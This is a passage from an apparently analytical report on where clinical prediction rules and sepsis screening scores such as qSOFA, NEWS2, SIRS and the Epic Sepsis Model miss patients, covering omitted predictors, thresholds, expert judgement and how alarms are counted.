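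Testing for this second omission requires different statistics. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) develops measures of "discrimination for benefit" and "calibration for benefit", which assess predictions of a treatment's effect rather than of the outcome. They are hard to apply because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by expected benefit would usually do more good than choosing them by risk if the estimates of benefit were accurate, but that real datasets can be too limited to produce accurate estimates. A rule owner may therefore know that the treatment affects people differently and still be unable to write a rule that accounts for it.

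### Do the staff know something the rule leaves out?

The owner of a rule may suspect that it omits a predictor without knowing which one. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that can be used in this situation. It checks whether the decisions of experts who could see more than the rule's inputs reflect the missing information.

Comparing the experts' accuracy with the rule's would not settle the matter. A doctor may notice something important that the rule lacks and still do worse overall, because she weighs the ordinary inputs carelessly or is inconsistent from one day to the next. The test therefore compares the doctors' decisions with reshuffled versions of the same decisions:

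1. Find pairs of patients whose inputs to the rule are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the doctors' decisions about the two patients, and leave the patients' inputs and outcomes as they were.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the reshuffled data.
4. Repeat this many times, and work out how often the reshuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

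Suppose two patients have the same readings. The doctor admits Ann, who later needs an operation, and sends Bob home, where he recovers. Swapping the two decisions would send Ann home and give Bob a bed he doesn't need, creating two errors where there were none. If doctors used only the rule's inputs and guesswork, such swaps would remove errors about as often as they added them. If swaps nearly always add errors, the doctors must have known something else about the patients.

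Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or has fainted during this illness. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not appear in the patient's records.

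A decision to admit counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met at least one of these criteria. The table compares the doctors with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
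| Whoever the doctor chooses | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule in the last row is the most accurate, but it would send home 27% of the patients who needed the hospital. If one miss is as harmful as nine needless admissions, the rule's errors would do more than twice as much harm as the doctors'. The rules with thresholds of 1 and 2 look much better. They miss slightly more patients than the doctors do but spare many others a needless stay, and a manager could make a reasonable case for using one of them to decide admissions.

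By contrast, among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, exchanging the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 reshuffled datasets did as well as the real one. The result doesn't depend on how one weighs misses against false alarms, since every exchange that changes the number of errors either adds one of each or removes one of each.

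So the doctors were using information that the nine inputs lack, and no formula that uses only those inputs could reproduce it. The test doesn't identify this information, which might have been the blood thinners or how pale the patient looked. The number of affected pairs is also small, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. A more serious worry is that admission may influence the outcome, since a patient already in a hospital bed is more likely to get a procedure. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency doctor, and that they could see when patients who had gone home came back. However, they could see only returns to the same hospital system, so their reply answers much of the objection but not all of it.

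### Putting the two together

If the score is better on average and the doctors know something extra, a hospital would like to use both. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried combining them for the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used 2,893 of the patients to form seven groups. Within each group, no flowchart of up to three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score should be able to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. In the remaining 724 patients, the doctors' decisions still helped predict who would do badly within these groups.

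Using the doctors' decisions to adjust every patient's prediction helped very little. The mean squared error, a standard measure of prediction error, was 0.136 with the doctors' decisions and 0.144 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking the doctors about only some patients was more promising. For each group of patients, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy leaves a single group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients who need the hospital and 53.6% of those who don't. When doctors decide every case, they admit 77.0% of the patients who don't need the hospital.

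These figures are less impressive beside the earlier table, where admitting everyone with a score above 2 gives about 97% and 57%. Alur and colleagues also picked the policy from 2,187 candidates based on its results on the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They point out that guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%. Their data are good evidence that the score omits something, but much weaker evidence that a hospital can gain a lot by consulting doctors in this way.

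### Good reasons to leave a predictor out

Omitting a predictor can be the right choice if staff often record it incorrectly. The gain in the example, 100 units for 1,000 patients, assumes that staff always know who has the sign. Suppose that nurses record it in 80 of the 100 patients who have it. Each of those escalations saves 1 unit on average, so the hospital gains 80. But each escalation of a patient without the sign loses 0.8. If nurses also record the sign by mistake in 11% of the other 900 patients, about 100 people, the gain disappears. The error rate could easily be higher than that if nurses check for the sign in poor light or in a hurry.

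Looking for the sign also takes time. Examining everyone prevents an average of one false alarm per ten patients, so it is worthwhile only if examining ten patients is less of a burden than one false alarm. Even when an agent reads the notes, someone has to examine the patient and write them.

Each new input also divides the patients into smaller groups, which makes it harder to learn how any one group fares. The nine inputs of the bleeding score already split the 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. Liu and colleagues cite research in which extra inputs made predictions worse. They also cite a competition to forecast events in families' lives, such as evictions and layoffs, where complex models did about as well as simple ones that used a few well-chosen facts. They add that collecting and linking more data about people exposes them to surveillance and leaks.

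Some inputs change once people know that a rule uses them. If a hospital tells its agent to page the team whenever the notes say "mottled", a worried nurse may learn to write "mottled" for any patient she wants a doctor to see. That may help the patient, but the word no longer means what it meant when the hospital measured the risk.

The law can also rule out an input that predicts well. Liu and colleagues analysed data on defendants in Cook County, Illinois, where a chart recommended supervised release based on the predicted risk that a person would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Among people with similar risks of missing court, supervision appeared to improve attendance more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. In these estimates, then, race helped predict the effect of supervision, and the chart omitted it. Liu and colleagues consider the estimates too preliminary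 to base policy on. Even if they were solid, an American court that chose whom to supervise by race would almost certainly violate the Constitution. When a rule's owner omits a predictor for a reason like this, the rule will fit some cases badly, but that isn't a specification error.

### The same mistake every time

An agent that follows the rule faithfully will page for none of the 20 sick patients with the unlisted sign, and checking again will give the same result as long as the inputs stay the same. Nurses who are free to call can catch some of these patients. If three nurses see each patient in a day, and each has an even chance of noticing the sign and acting on it, the chance that none of them calls is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. On average, two or three of the 20 would go without a call. This somewhat overstates how well the nurses would do, because it treats their oversights as independent,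 and colleagues with the same training on the same busy ward tend to overlook the same things.

Different algorithms can make similar decisions, and so similar mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture". *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared how eight leading algorithms and three radiologists assessed 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight algorithms called the same 148 patients positive. The published rates imply that 42 of those patients had no collapse, so all eight algorithms were wrong about them. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42.

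The three radiologists also differed in their misses, overlooking 17, 29 and 7 of the 106 patients in this group who had a collapse. Counting both misses and false alarms, they made 41, 51 and 41 errors, compared with the algorithms' 42. If one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, calling everyone positive was by far the best policy. The radiologists' judgements contained information that the algorithms' verdicts lacked, but under that weighting a hospital would have done worse by simply letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so whatever advantage they had came from reading the same image differently, not from an input the algorithms lacked.

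Variation in decisions is useful only when it is related to the patient. If nurses called for a random half of the 1,000 patients, the expected cost would be 652, nearly double that of following the flawed rule. *Auditing for Human Expertise* mentions a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A sentencing rule that did not depend on game results would have treated those children better.

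A consistent error is also easier to correct once someone finds it. The hospital can change one instruction and protect every later patient who has the sign, whereas retraining several hundred nurses might take a year and only partly work. But to find the error, the hospital has to follow up patients for whom the agent raised no alarm and have a record of the sign that the rule ignores.

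## What sepsis and deterioration scores leave out

Researchers have tested several sepsis scores by calculating them for every patient in a group, including those who set off no alarm, and later checking who had sepsis or died. This shows how many patients a score misses, but not why. The score may leave out a predictor, its threshold may be too high, or the hospital may be using it for a purpose its developers did not intend.

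### Three scores for one patient

Much of the research concerns SIRS, qSOFA and NEWS2. SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) is a set of signs that the body is reacting to an infection or injury. *Unpacking Prevalence and Dichotomy in Quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* recounts that a 1991 conference defined sepsis by this response. Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition that researchers now use most, requires organ damage instead. It measures this with SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems and needs several blood tests. A patient has sepsis if an infection raises the SOFA total by 2 points or more.

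qSOFA is a quick version for the bedside. Its developers proposed it for finding patients with suspected infection, outside intensive care, who were at high risk of dying or of another poor outcome, according to *Accuracy of the qSOFA Score and RED Sign in Predicting Critical Care*. The table applies all three scores to the man whose legs were mottled four days after bowel surgery.

| Score | Inputs | Trigger | Original purpose | His result |
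|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | Temperature above 38°C or below 36°C; pulse above 90; more than 20 breaths a minute or low carbon dioxide in the blood; abnormal white cell count | 2 of 4 | Defining sepsis | 2, alarm |
| qSOFA | Systolic blood pressure of 100 or less; 22 or more breaths a minute; altered mental state | 2 of 3 | Predicting poor outcomes in suspected infection | 1, no alarm |
| NEWS2 | The seven measurements described earlier | 5 points | Detecting acute illness of any kind | 4, no alarm |

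Only SIRS flags him, because of his pulse and breathing, but it flags many other patients too. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* cites one study in which nearly half of ward patients met the criteria, and another in which up to 64% did at some point in their stay.

The same article reports that in a 2015 study by Kaukonen and colleagues, the two-criteria rule still missed one in eight patients with severe sepsis, the older name for sepsis with organ damage. Under the 1991 definition, the rule could not miss anyone, because a patient with an infection and fewer than two SIRS criteria did not count as having sepsis. The misses appeared when researchers began to identify severe cases by organ damage, without also requiring two SIRS criteria.

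None of the three scores includes the patient's age, chronic illnesses or medicines, or the nurse's level of concern. Only SIRS uses laboratory results. All three use a single set of readings, so a patient whose NEWS2 total has risen from 1 to 4 since breakfast gets the same score as one whose total has fallen from 8 to 4.

Medicines can cause harm here by changing the readings that the scores use. Beta-blockers, which many older people take for their hearts, slow the pulse. If the man took one and his pulse were 84 rather than 104, his NEWS2 total would be 3 and he would meet only one SIRS criterion, so no score would raise an alarm, although he would be just as ill. Paracetamol taken for his wound pain could hide a fever in the same way.

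The effect of leaving out age and chronic illness is easier to measure. Xythalis, Kalafati and colleagues (2026), in *A Real‐Time Prospective Evaluation of the Prognostic Accuracy of SIRS, MEWS, NEWS2*, studied 530 people with infections who came to an emergency department in Athens. Nurses calculated the scores on arrival. Within 28 days, 46 patients had died in hospital, 13 of whom had scored below 2 on qSOFA. All 13 were 65 or older and had a chronic illness.

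With NEWS2, by contrast, only one of the 274 patients who scored below 5 died, so adding age to the score could have saved at most one of them. Among patients who scored 5 or more, 20.7% of the older ones died, compared with 2.3% of the younger ones. This doesn't mean a hospital could safely send fewer doctors to the younger group, since these patients were treated and the younger ones may have survived because of that treatment.

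### Omission, threshold or purpose

*Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings* (Tong and Deng, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these scores outside rich countries. It pools 27 studies covering 30,310 adults in 14 low- and middle-income countries. The table gives its estimates for the three scores. The last two columns add the harm per 1,000 patients, measured in false alarms, with each missed case counted as nine false alarms.

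| Score | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Harm if 4% have sepsis | Harm if 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 22 | 51% | 83% | 0.74 | 340 | 1,018 |
| NEWS or NEWS2 | 5 | 78% | 64% | 0.77 | 425 | 684 |
| SIRS | 7 | 86% | 32% | 0.62 | 703 | 796 |
| Alarm for nobody | – | 0% | 100% | – | 360 | 1,800 |
| Alarm for everybody | – | 100% | 0% | – | 960 | 800 |

qSOFA misses about half the cases. Tong and Deng work out what that means for a patient who has a 40% chance of sepsis before anyone calculates the score. A positive result raises the chance to 67%, and a negative one lowers it only to 28%, which is still far too high to send anybody home.

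The Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA for hospitals that screen acutely ill patients with a single tool, and rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. MEWS, the Modified Early Warning Score, is a vital-sign score similar to NEWS. SIRS ranks patients less accurately than qSOFA, but the last column of the table shows why preferring it can be reasonable. When sepsis is common and missing a case is dangerous, SIRS does less harm because it misses fewer people, though it is barely better than an alarm for every patient. When sepsis is rare, qSOFA does less harm. The 4% column is only a rough guide, because the pooled studies mostly looked at patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and the scores would probably have a higher specificity among patients who came in for something else, such as a broken wrist.

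Much of the gap in sensitivity between qSOFA (51%) and NEWS (78%) may come from the trigger each score uses rather than from qSOFA's missing inputs. Their AUROCs are close, with widely overlapping margins of error, so the two scores may rank patients about equally well. But a hospital can't adjust qSOFA much, because the only lower trigger is 1 point, which would include anyone who took 22 breaths a minute.

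A score's trigger threshold affects how many sepsis cases it detects. Wallgren, Sjölin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of NEWS2, RETTS, clinical judgment and the Predict Sepsis screening tools*, followed 323 patients whom Stockholm ambulance crews suspected of having an infection, 144 of whom had sepsis. Raising the NEWS2 trigger from 5 to 7, with the same inputs, lowered sensitivity from 74% to 58% and raised specificity from 61% to 78%.

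The same study tested whether more inputs helped, using three new scores its researchers had built for use in ambulances. One combined vital signs with symptoms and a blood test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. Another used only vital signs, with cut-offs chosen for sepsis. Both had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for NEWS2, so the extra inputs made no visible difference once the cut-offs suited sepsis. However, the researchers developed the scores within the same project, and they still need testing elsewhere.

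A small study in Yokohama is harder to interpret. *A Screening Tool to Predict Sepsis in Patients With Suspected Infection* (Oi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) covers 75 emergency patients with suspected infection, 48 of whom had sepsis. qSOFA missed 16 of the 48. Many of the 16 had pneumonia and low blood oxygen, but normal blood pressure and either a clear mind or normal breathing. NEWS2 includes oxygen saturation and qSOFA does not, so its absence from qSOFA looks like a true omission.

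Oi and colleagues then added lactate to qSOFA. Sensitivity rose from 66.7% to 87.5%, but specificity fell from 100% to 81.4%. They conclude that the combination improves detection without compromising specificity, which doesn't fit their figures. The average of the two percentages barely moved, from 83.3% to 84.4%. The new rule caught ten more cases and raised five more false alarms. That trade-off is excellent if misses are much worse than false alarms, but lowering the threshold on the original qSOFA inputs might have had a similar effect.

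qSOFA was designed to predict death, but this explains less of its poor performance in screening for sepsis than one might expect. At a threshold of 2, it seems to miss about as many deaths as diagnoses. Tong and Deng found a sensitivity of 50% in studies that tested it against a diagnosis of sepsis and 53% in studies that tested it against death in hospital. *The sensitivity of qSOFA calculated at triage and during emergency department treatment* cites a study of 30,677 patients in which early warning scores predicted death better than qSOFA did, and another in which qSOFA caught only 19.5% of those who died within 28 days. In Athens, however, qSOFA predicted death about as well as NEWS2, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77, which suggests that it predicts death well but screens badly.

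Scores can also fail because nobody takes the measurements. *Sepsis incidence, suspicion, prediction and mortality in emergency medical services* (Piedmont, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2024), a study of German ambulances, is the source of the sensitivity and specificity that Zhou and colleagues quote for NEWS2. The cohort had more than 221,000 cases, but these two figures come from the 4,503 adults whose ambulance and insurance records the researchers could link, and only 78 of them had sepsis. Crews recorded a complete set of vital signs in just 8.2% of all documented cases, and fewer than half of the patients with sepsis had a recorded temperature. The researchers had to fill in missing values, and they left the white cell count out of SIRS because ambulance crews don't measure it. SIRS then caught 28.2% of sepsis cases, a third of its sensitivity in Tong and Deng's pooled studies.

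Piedmont and colleagues also checked whether different scores identified different patients. At least one of SIRS, qSOFA, MEWS and NEWS2 was positive in 24.2% of cases, but all four were positive in only 0.8%. Combining the scores still added little, because NEWS2 alone identified 57 of the 78 patients with sepsis and the other three identified only three more. All four missed the remaining 18, or 23%. Unrecorded temperatures may account for some of these. Others probably had normal vital signs at the time, so no threshold would have flagged them. Wallgren and colleagues cite research in which more than a third of patients with severe infection had normal vital signs.

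### Do people at the bedside know more?

If the missing information is visible at the bedside, the judgement of experienced staff should beat the scores. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the emergency department of an American hospital that treats many poor patients. The study covered critically ill patients, excluding those with injuries or an obvious diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after a patient arrived, and again after an hour, the physician marked an overall impression, or "gestalt", on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these marks with SIRS, SOFA, qSOFA, MEWS and a statistical model.

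The physicians' first impression had an AUROC of 0.90, higher than every score at both times, according to a summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine. The test slightly favoured the physicians, because a patient counted as having sepsis if the hospital's discharge diagnosis included it. A doctor who suspects sepsis in the first 15 minutes orders tests and antibiotics for it, and colleagues who read those notes may be more likely to record sepsis as the discharge diagnosis.

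In the Stockholm study, by contrast, the judgement of ambulance staff caught 40% of the patients with sepsis, while NEWS2 with a trigger of 5 caught 74%. Caution alone doesn't explain this result, although a high threshold for suspecting sepsis could make staff miss more patients even if they knew things the score leaves out. NEWS2 with a trigger of 7 still had both higher sensitivity (58%) and higher specificity (78%, compared with 74% for the staff).

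The way the crews recorded their judgement probably explains part of it. The study counted a crew as judging that a patient had sepsis only if they entered the code for sepsis as the main condition. A nurse who thought that a woman had pneumonia and was becoming dangerously ill might well have entered a different code. Knack and colleagues, by contrast, asked every physician the same direct question and had them answer on a scale of a hundred steps. In the German records, paramedics did not record a suspicion of sepsis in any of 106,936 cases. That does not prove they never suspected it, though Piedmont and colleagues think it unlikely that crews often passed on such suspicions by word of mouth.

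The crews in Stockholm had also used their judgement before the comparison began, because the study included only patients whom ambulance staff suspected of having an infection. The study therefore tested NEWS2 on a group that people had already selected, and did not measure how it would have performed among everyone the ambulances carried. Emergency physicians also have more training in diagnosis than ambulance crews, and that training is easier to use during a quarter of an hour in a hospital room than in a moving vehicle.

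In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (2025), Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues asked physicians in Basel to assess 444 patients with signs of infection and a NEWS of at least 2. After a short first look at each patient, before any blood tests or scans, the physicians rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10 and said whether they thought the patient had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days.

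| Question | Physician's impression (AUROC) | NEWS (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the infection bacterial? | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Will the patient die within 30 days? | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On the first question, the physicians also did better than three blood tests that doctors commonly use, the best of which reached 0.76. This study checked the physicians' answers more strictly than the American study did. When laboratory tests didn't settle the cause, experts who had not seen the physicians' ratings decided it from the records. On the second question, the physicians did no better than the score. They correctly predicted 16 deaths but expected 12 other patients who died to live.

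The difference makes sense. NEWS has no input that separates bacterial from viral infections, whereas a physician can learn that a patient has had burning urination for three days. But vital signs already capture much of the observable risk of death. The physicians also knew the vital signs, so their impression was partly based on the same data as the score. The analysis also adjusted every measure for age and sex, which NEWS normally leaves out.

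This suggests that the information NEWS2 leaves out by relying on vital signs may matter little when the ward agent decides who needs a doctor quickly, but would matter a lot if it had to decide who needs antibiotics. However, a bacterial infection isn't the same as sepsis, and the Basel study did not test how well physicians recognised sepsis.

Nurses see patients far more often than doctors do. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that they write their concerns throughout the electronic record, for example in comments beside the readings, where colleagues rarely look. Its example is CONCERN, an early warning system that searches the record for signs that a nurse is worried. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system looks at how often and when nurses assess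 a patient, and produces a new risk score every hour. A nurse who takes a blood pressure at two in the morning, three hours before it is due, has usually noticed something worrying, so the early check is informative even if the reading is normal.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a randomised trial of 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, published in 2025. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. This is the strongest evidence that nurses hold useful information that vital signs lack, because it concerns deaths and not just rankings. But because the trial compared units with and without the whole system, it can't show how much of the benefit came from what the nurses knew and how much from an hourly reminder to look at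 patients again.

A system like this also depends on nurses being free to check a patient early on a hunch. If a hospital gave the timing of observations to an agent that kept strictly to the schedule, the timing would no longer show when a nurse was worried.

### More inputs: the Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that wants to use more inputs than NEWS2 does can let software combine them. The best-known attempt is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals. The first version came out in 2018 and scored each patient based on a weighted sum of facts in the record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Several outside evaluations then found that it ranked patients poorly.

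One of the model's predictors was antibiotics, which predict sepsis very well because doctors give them to patients they think have it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at two o'clock. The model's score jumps at a quarter past two, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at five. A researcher who compares those last two times will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor had started treatment before the alarm and learned nothing from it.

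*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of how much this mattered. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the predictions that the first version made before treatment began, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An extra input that only repeats what staff have already decided can therefore improve a model's figures without improving care.

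Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses 66 features of the record, which its developers selected from 900 candidates. These features include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' assessments, so the model fills most of the gaps in the three bedside scores. A hospital can also retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the model through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of cases.

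| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This is a clear improvement on the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. The first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. The second version also did well in the harder test, in which Wong and colleagues counted only predictions from before clinicians first showed suspicion by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and in the cases it caught, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians.

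Still, at least 74% of the alarms were false at every site. The MetroHealth model had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than the Oregon model, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. More inputs improve how well a model ranks patients by risk, but they don't change how rare sepsis is.

Much of the apparent gap between NEWS2 and a score with an AUROC of 0.9 comes from who is in the studies. These studies include everyone who comes to the hospital, and most of those people are easy to tell apart from a patient with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. NEWS2 reached 0.73 in Stockholm among people with suspected infections, but those were different patients in a different country,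 so the similar figures don't show that the two scores are equally good.

The model may also lack a value for one of its inputs. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If none of them set off a useful alarm, the cut-off of 14 caught 60% of the other 69.9%, or about 42% of all cases. The figures for the other three systems would be between 48% and 54%. Hospitals would then miss about half of sepsis cases, rather than the four in ten implied by "60% sensitivity", and many of the missed patients would be among those who arrived sickest.

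### Why a cut-off does not travel

The cut-offs in the table range from 14 to 37. Suppose a manager at a hospital like Michigan reads that Emory, a respected hospital, uses 37 and tells an agent to page the team at that score. The agent will follow this precise instruction perfectly but catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer, because Michigan's patients reach the same level of danger at lower scores. A hospital like Emory that copied Michigan's cut-off of 14 would overwhelm its staff with alarms.

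The score has no fixed unit. It runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues stress that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Each hospital also retrains the model on its own records, so a 37 at Emory and a 37 at Michigan come from models with different parameters. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections that patients arrive with than the more complex ones that begin in hospital, and large referral centres such as Michigan treat more of the hospital-onset infections.

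A hospital wants to alert staff at a set level of risk, such as 10% if it considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms. It has to use local records to find the score at which its own patients reach that risk. A manager who copies another hospital's cutoff score gets a rule with the same wording that alerts at a different level of risk. This is a specification error because the rule's owner has not accepted the extra misses and would not accept them if someone counted them.

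A correctly calculated cut-off can still be wrong if the calculation is designed for the wrong goal. Wong and colleagues chose 60% sensitivity to compare sites, and did not propose it as a target. Dutta and colleagues used a standard formula that balances sensitivity against specificity, and arrived at a cut-off of 9. More than a fifth of all visits reached it, and 11.4% of those had sepsis. That average includes patients with very high scores, so those who scored exactly 9 presumably had a lower risk, and a hospital that acts when the risk of sepsis reaches 10% would want a higher cut-off. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the same formula gave 18, so a single cut-off may not suit every group of patients in a hospital.

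### Counting cases and counting alarms

All of these figures depend on the definition of sepsis, and definitions differ. Dutta and colleagues tested one model's scores against three definitions in 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value at a balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by American hospitals | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
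| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A hospital could choose the sepsis definition that suits its argument. For the same model and patients, the ranking is best under SEP-1, while the share of correct alarms is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many visits meet that definition. If a patient meets Sepsis-3 but not SEP-1, the same alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second.

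The usual way of applying Sepsis-3 to hospital records creates a more serious problem. Researchers can't see an infection in a database, so they look for evidence that a doctor suspected one, usually an order for a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. Suppose a man dies of sepsis that nobody on the ward suspected, and the model raised no alarm. The study would record him as a patient without sepsis and count the lack of an alarm as correct, even though the patients whom both the score and the staff overlook are the ones a hospital most needs to find.

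An alarm that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can also make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm is then more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that the share of visits with sepsis had not changed after the new model arrived. This is reassuring about the switch, but it is weaker evidence about alarms in general because an older model had already been sending them. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

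The last choice is whether to count patients or predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets several hundred. Most studies reduce these to one number per visit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the analysis both ways for 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. It uses a cut-off of 25 and the version of the model that Epic supplies, before any local retraining.

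The first analysis used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alarms for each correct one. For each hour of a stay, the second analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one.

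The first method overstates the model's accuracy for two reasons. It ignores false alarms set off days before a patient developed sepsis. Also, patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, so the model has little time to be wrong about them. Wong and colleagues found a similar though smaller drop. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alarms to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, compared with 4 to 8 to find one who developed it at any point in the stay.

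Both counts are correct. A hospital that uses the score once, to put patients on a watch list, can rely on the per-patient figures. An agent that reads every new score and pages someone whenever it passes the cut-off will produce results much closer to the second set of figures. A manager who approved the agent because of an AUROC of 0.86 would be surprised by the number of pages.

One way to reduce alarms is to mute them for eight hours after one goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this kind of muting and calculate that it would greatly reduce the number of alarms, though not the share that are false. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour mute to their hourly analysis, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which then mutes the later, correct one. Muting is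 also an operational rule, and it uses only the time since the last alarm, so the agent stays silent about a patient whose score has doubled since then, just as it does about one who is getting better.

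## When the alarm is right and the prescribed treatment is wrong

Even a correct sepsis alarm can lead to harm, because it usually starts a treatment that may not suit every patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a near miss of this kind at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago the nurse Adam Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

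Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. People on dialysis have kidneys that can't remove enough water, so a large volume of fluid can build up in their lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one nurse's account. The hospital told the magazine that it could not comment on a specific case, and that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the article as its only report and gives no developer for the alert. The woman never received the fluids, so nobody can know how they would have affected her. The software only raised the flag, and people were carrying out the protocol until one of them stopped.

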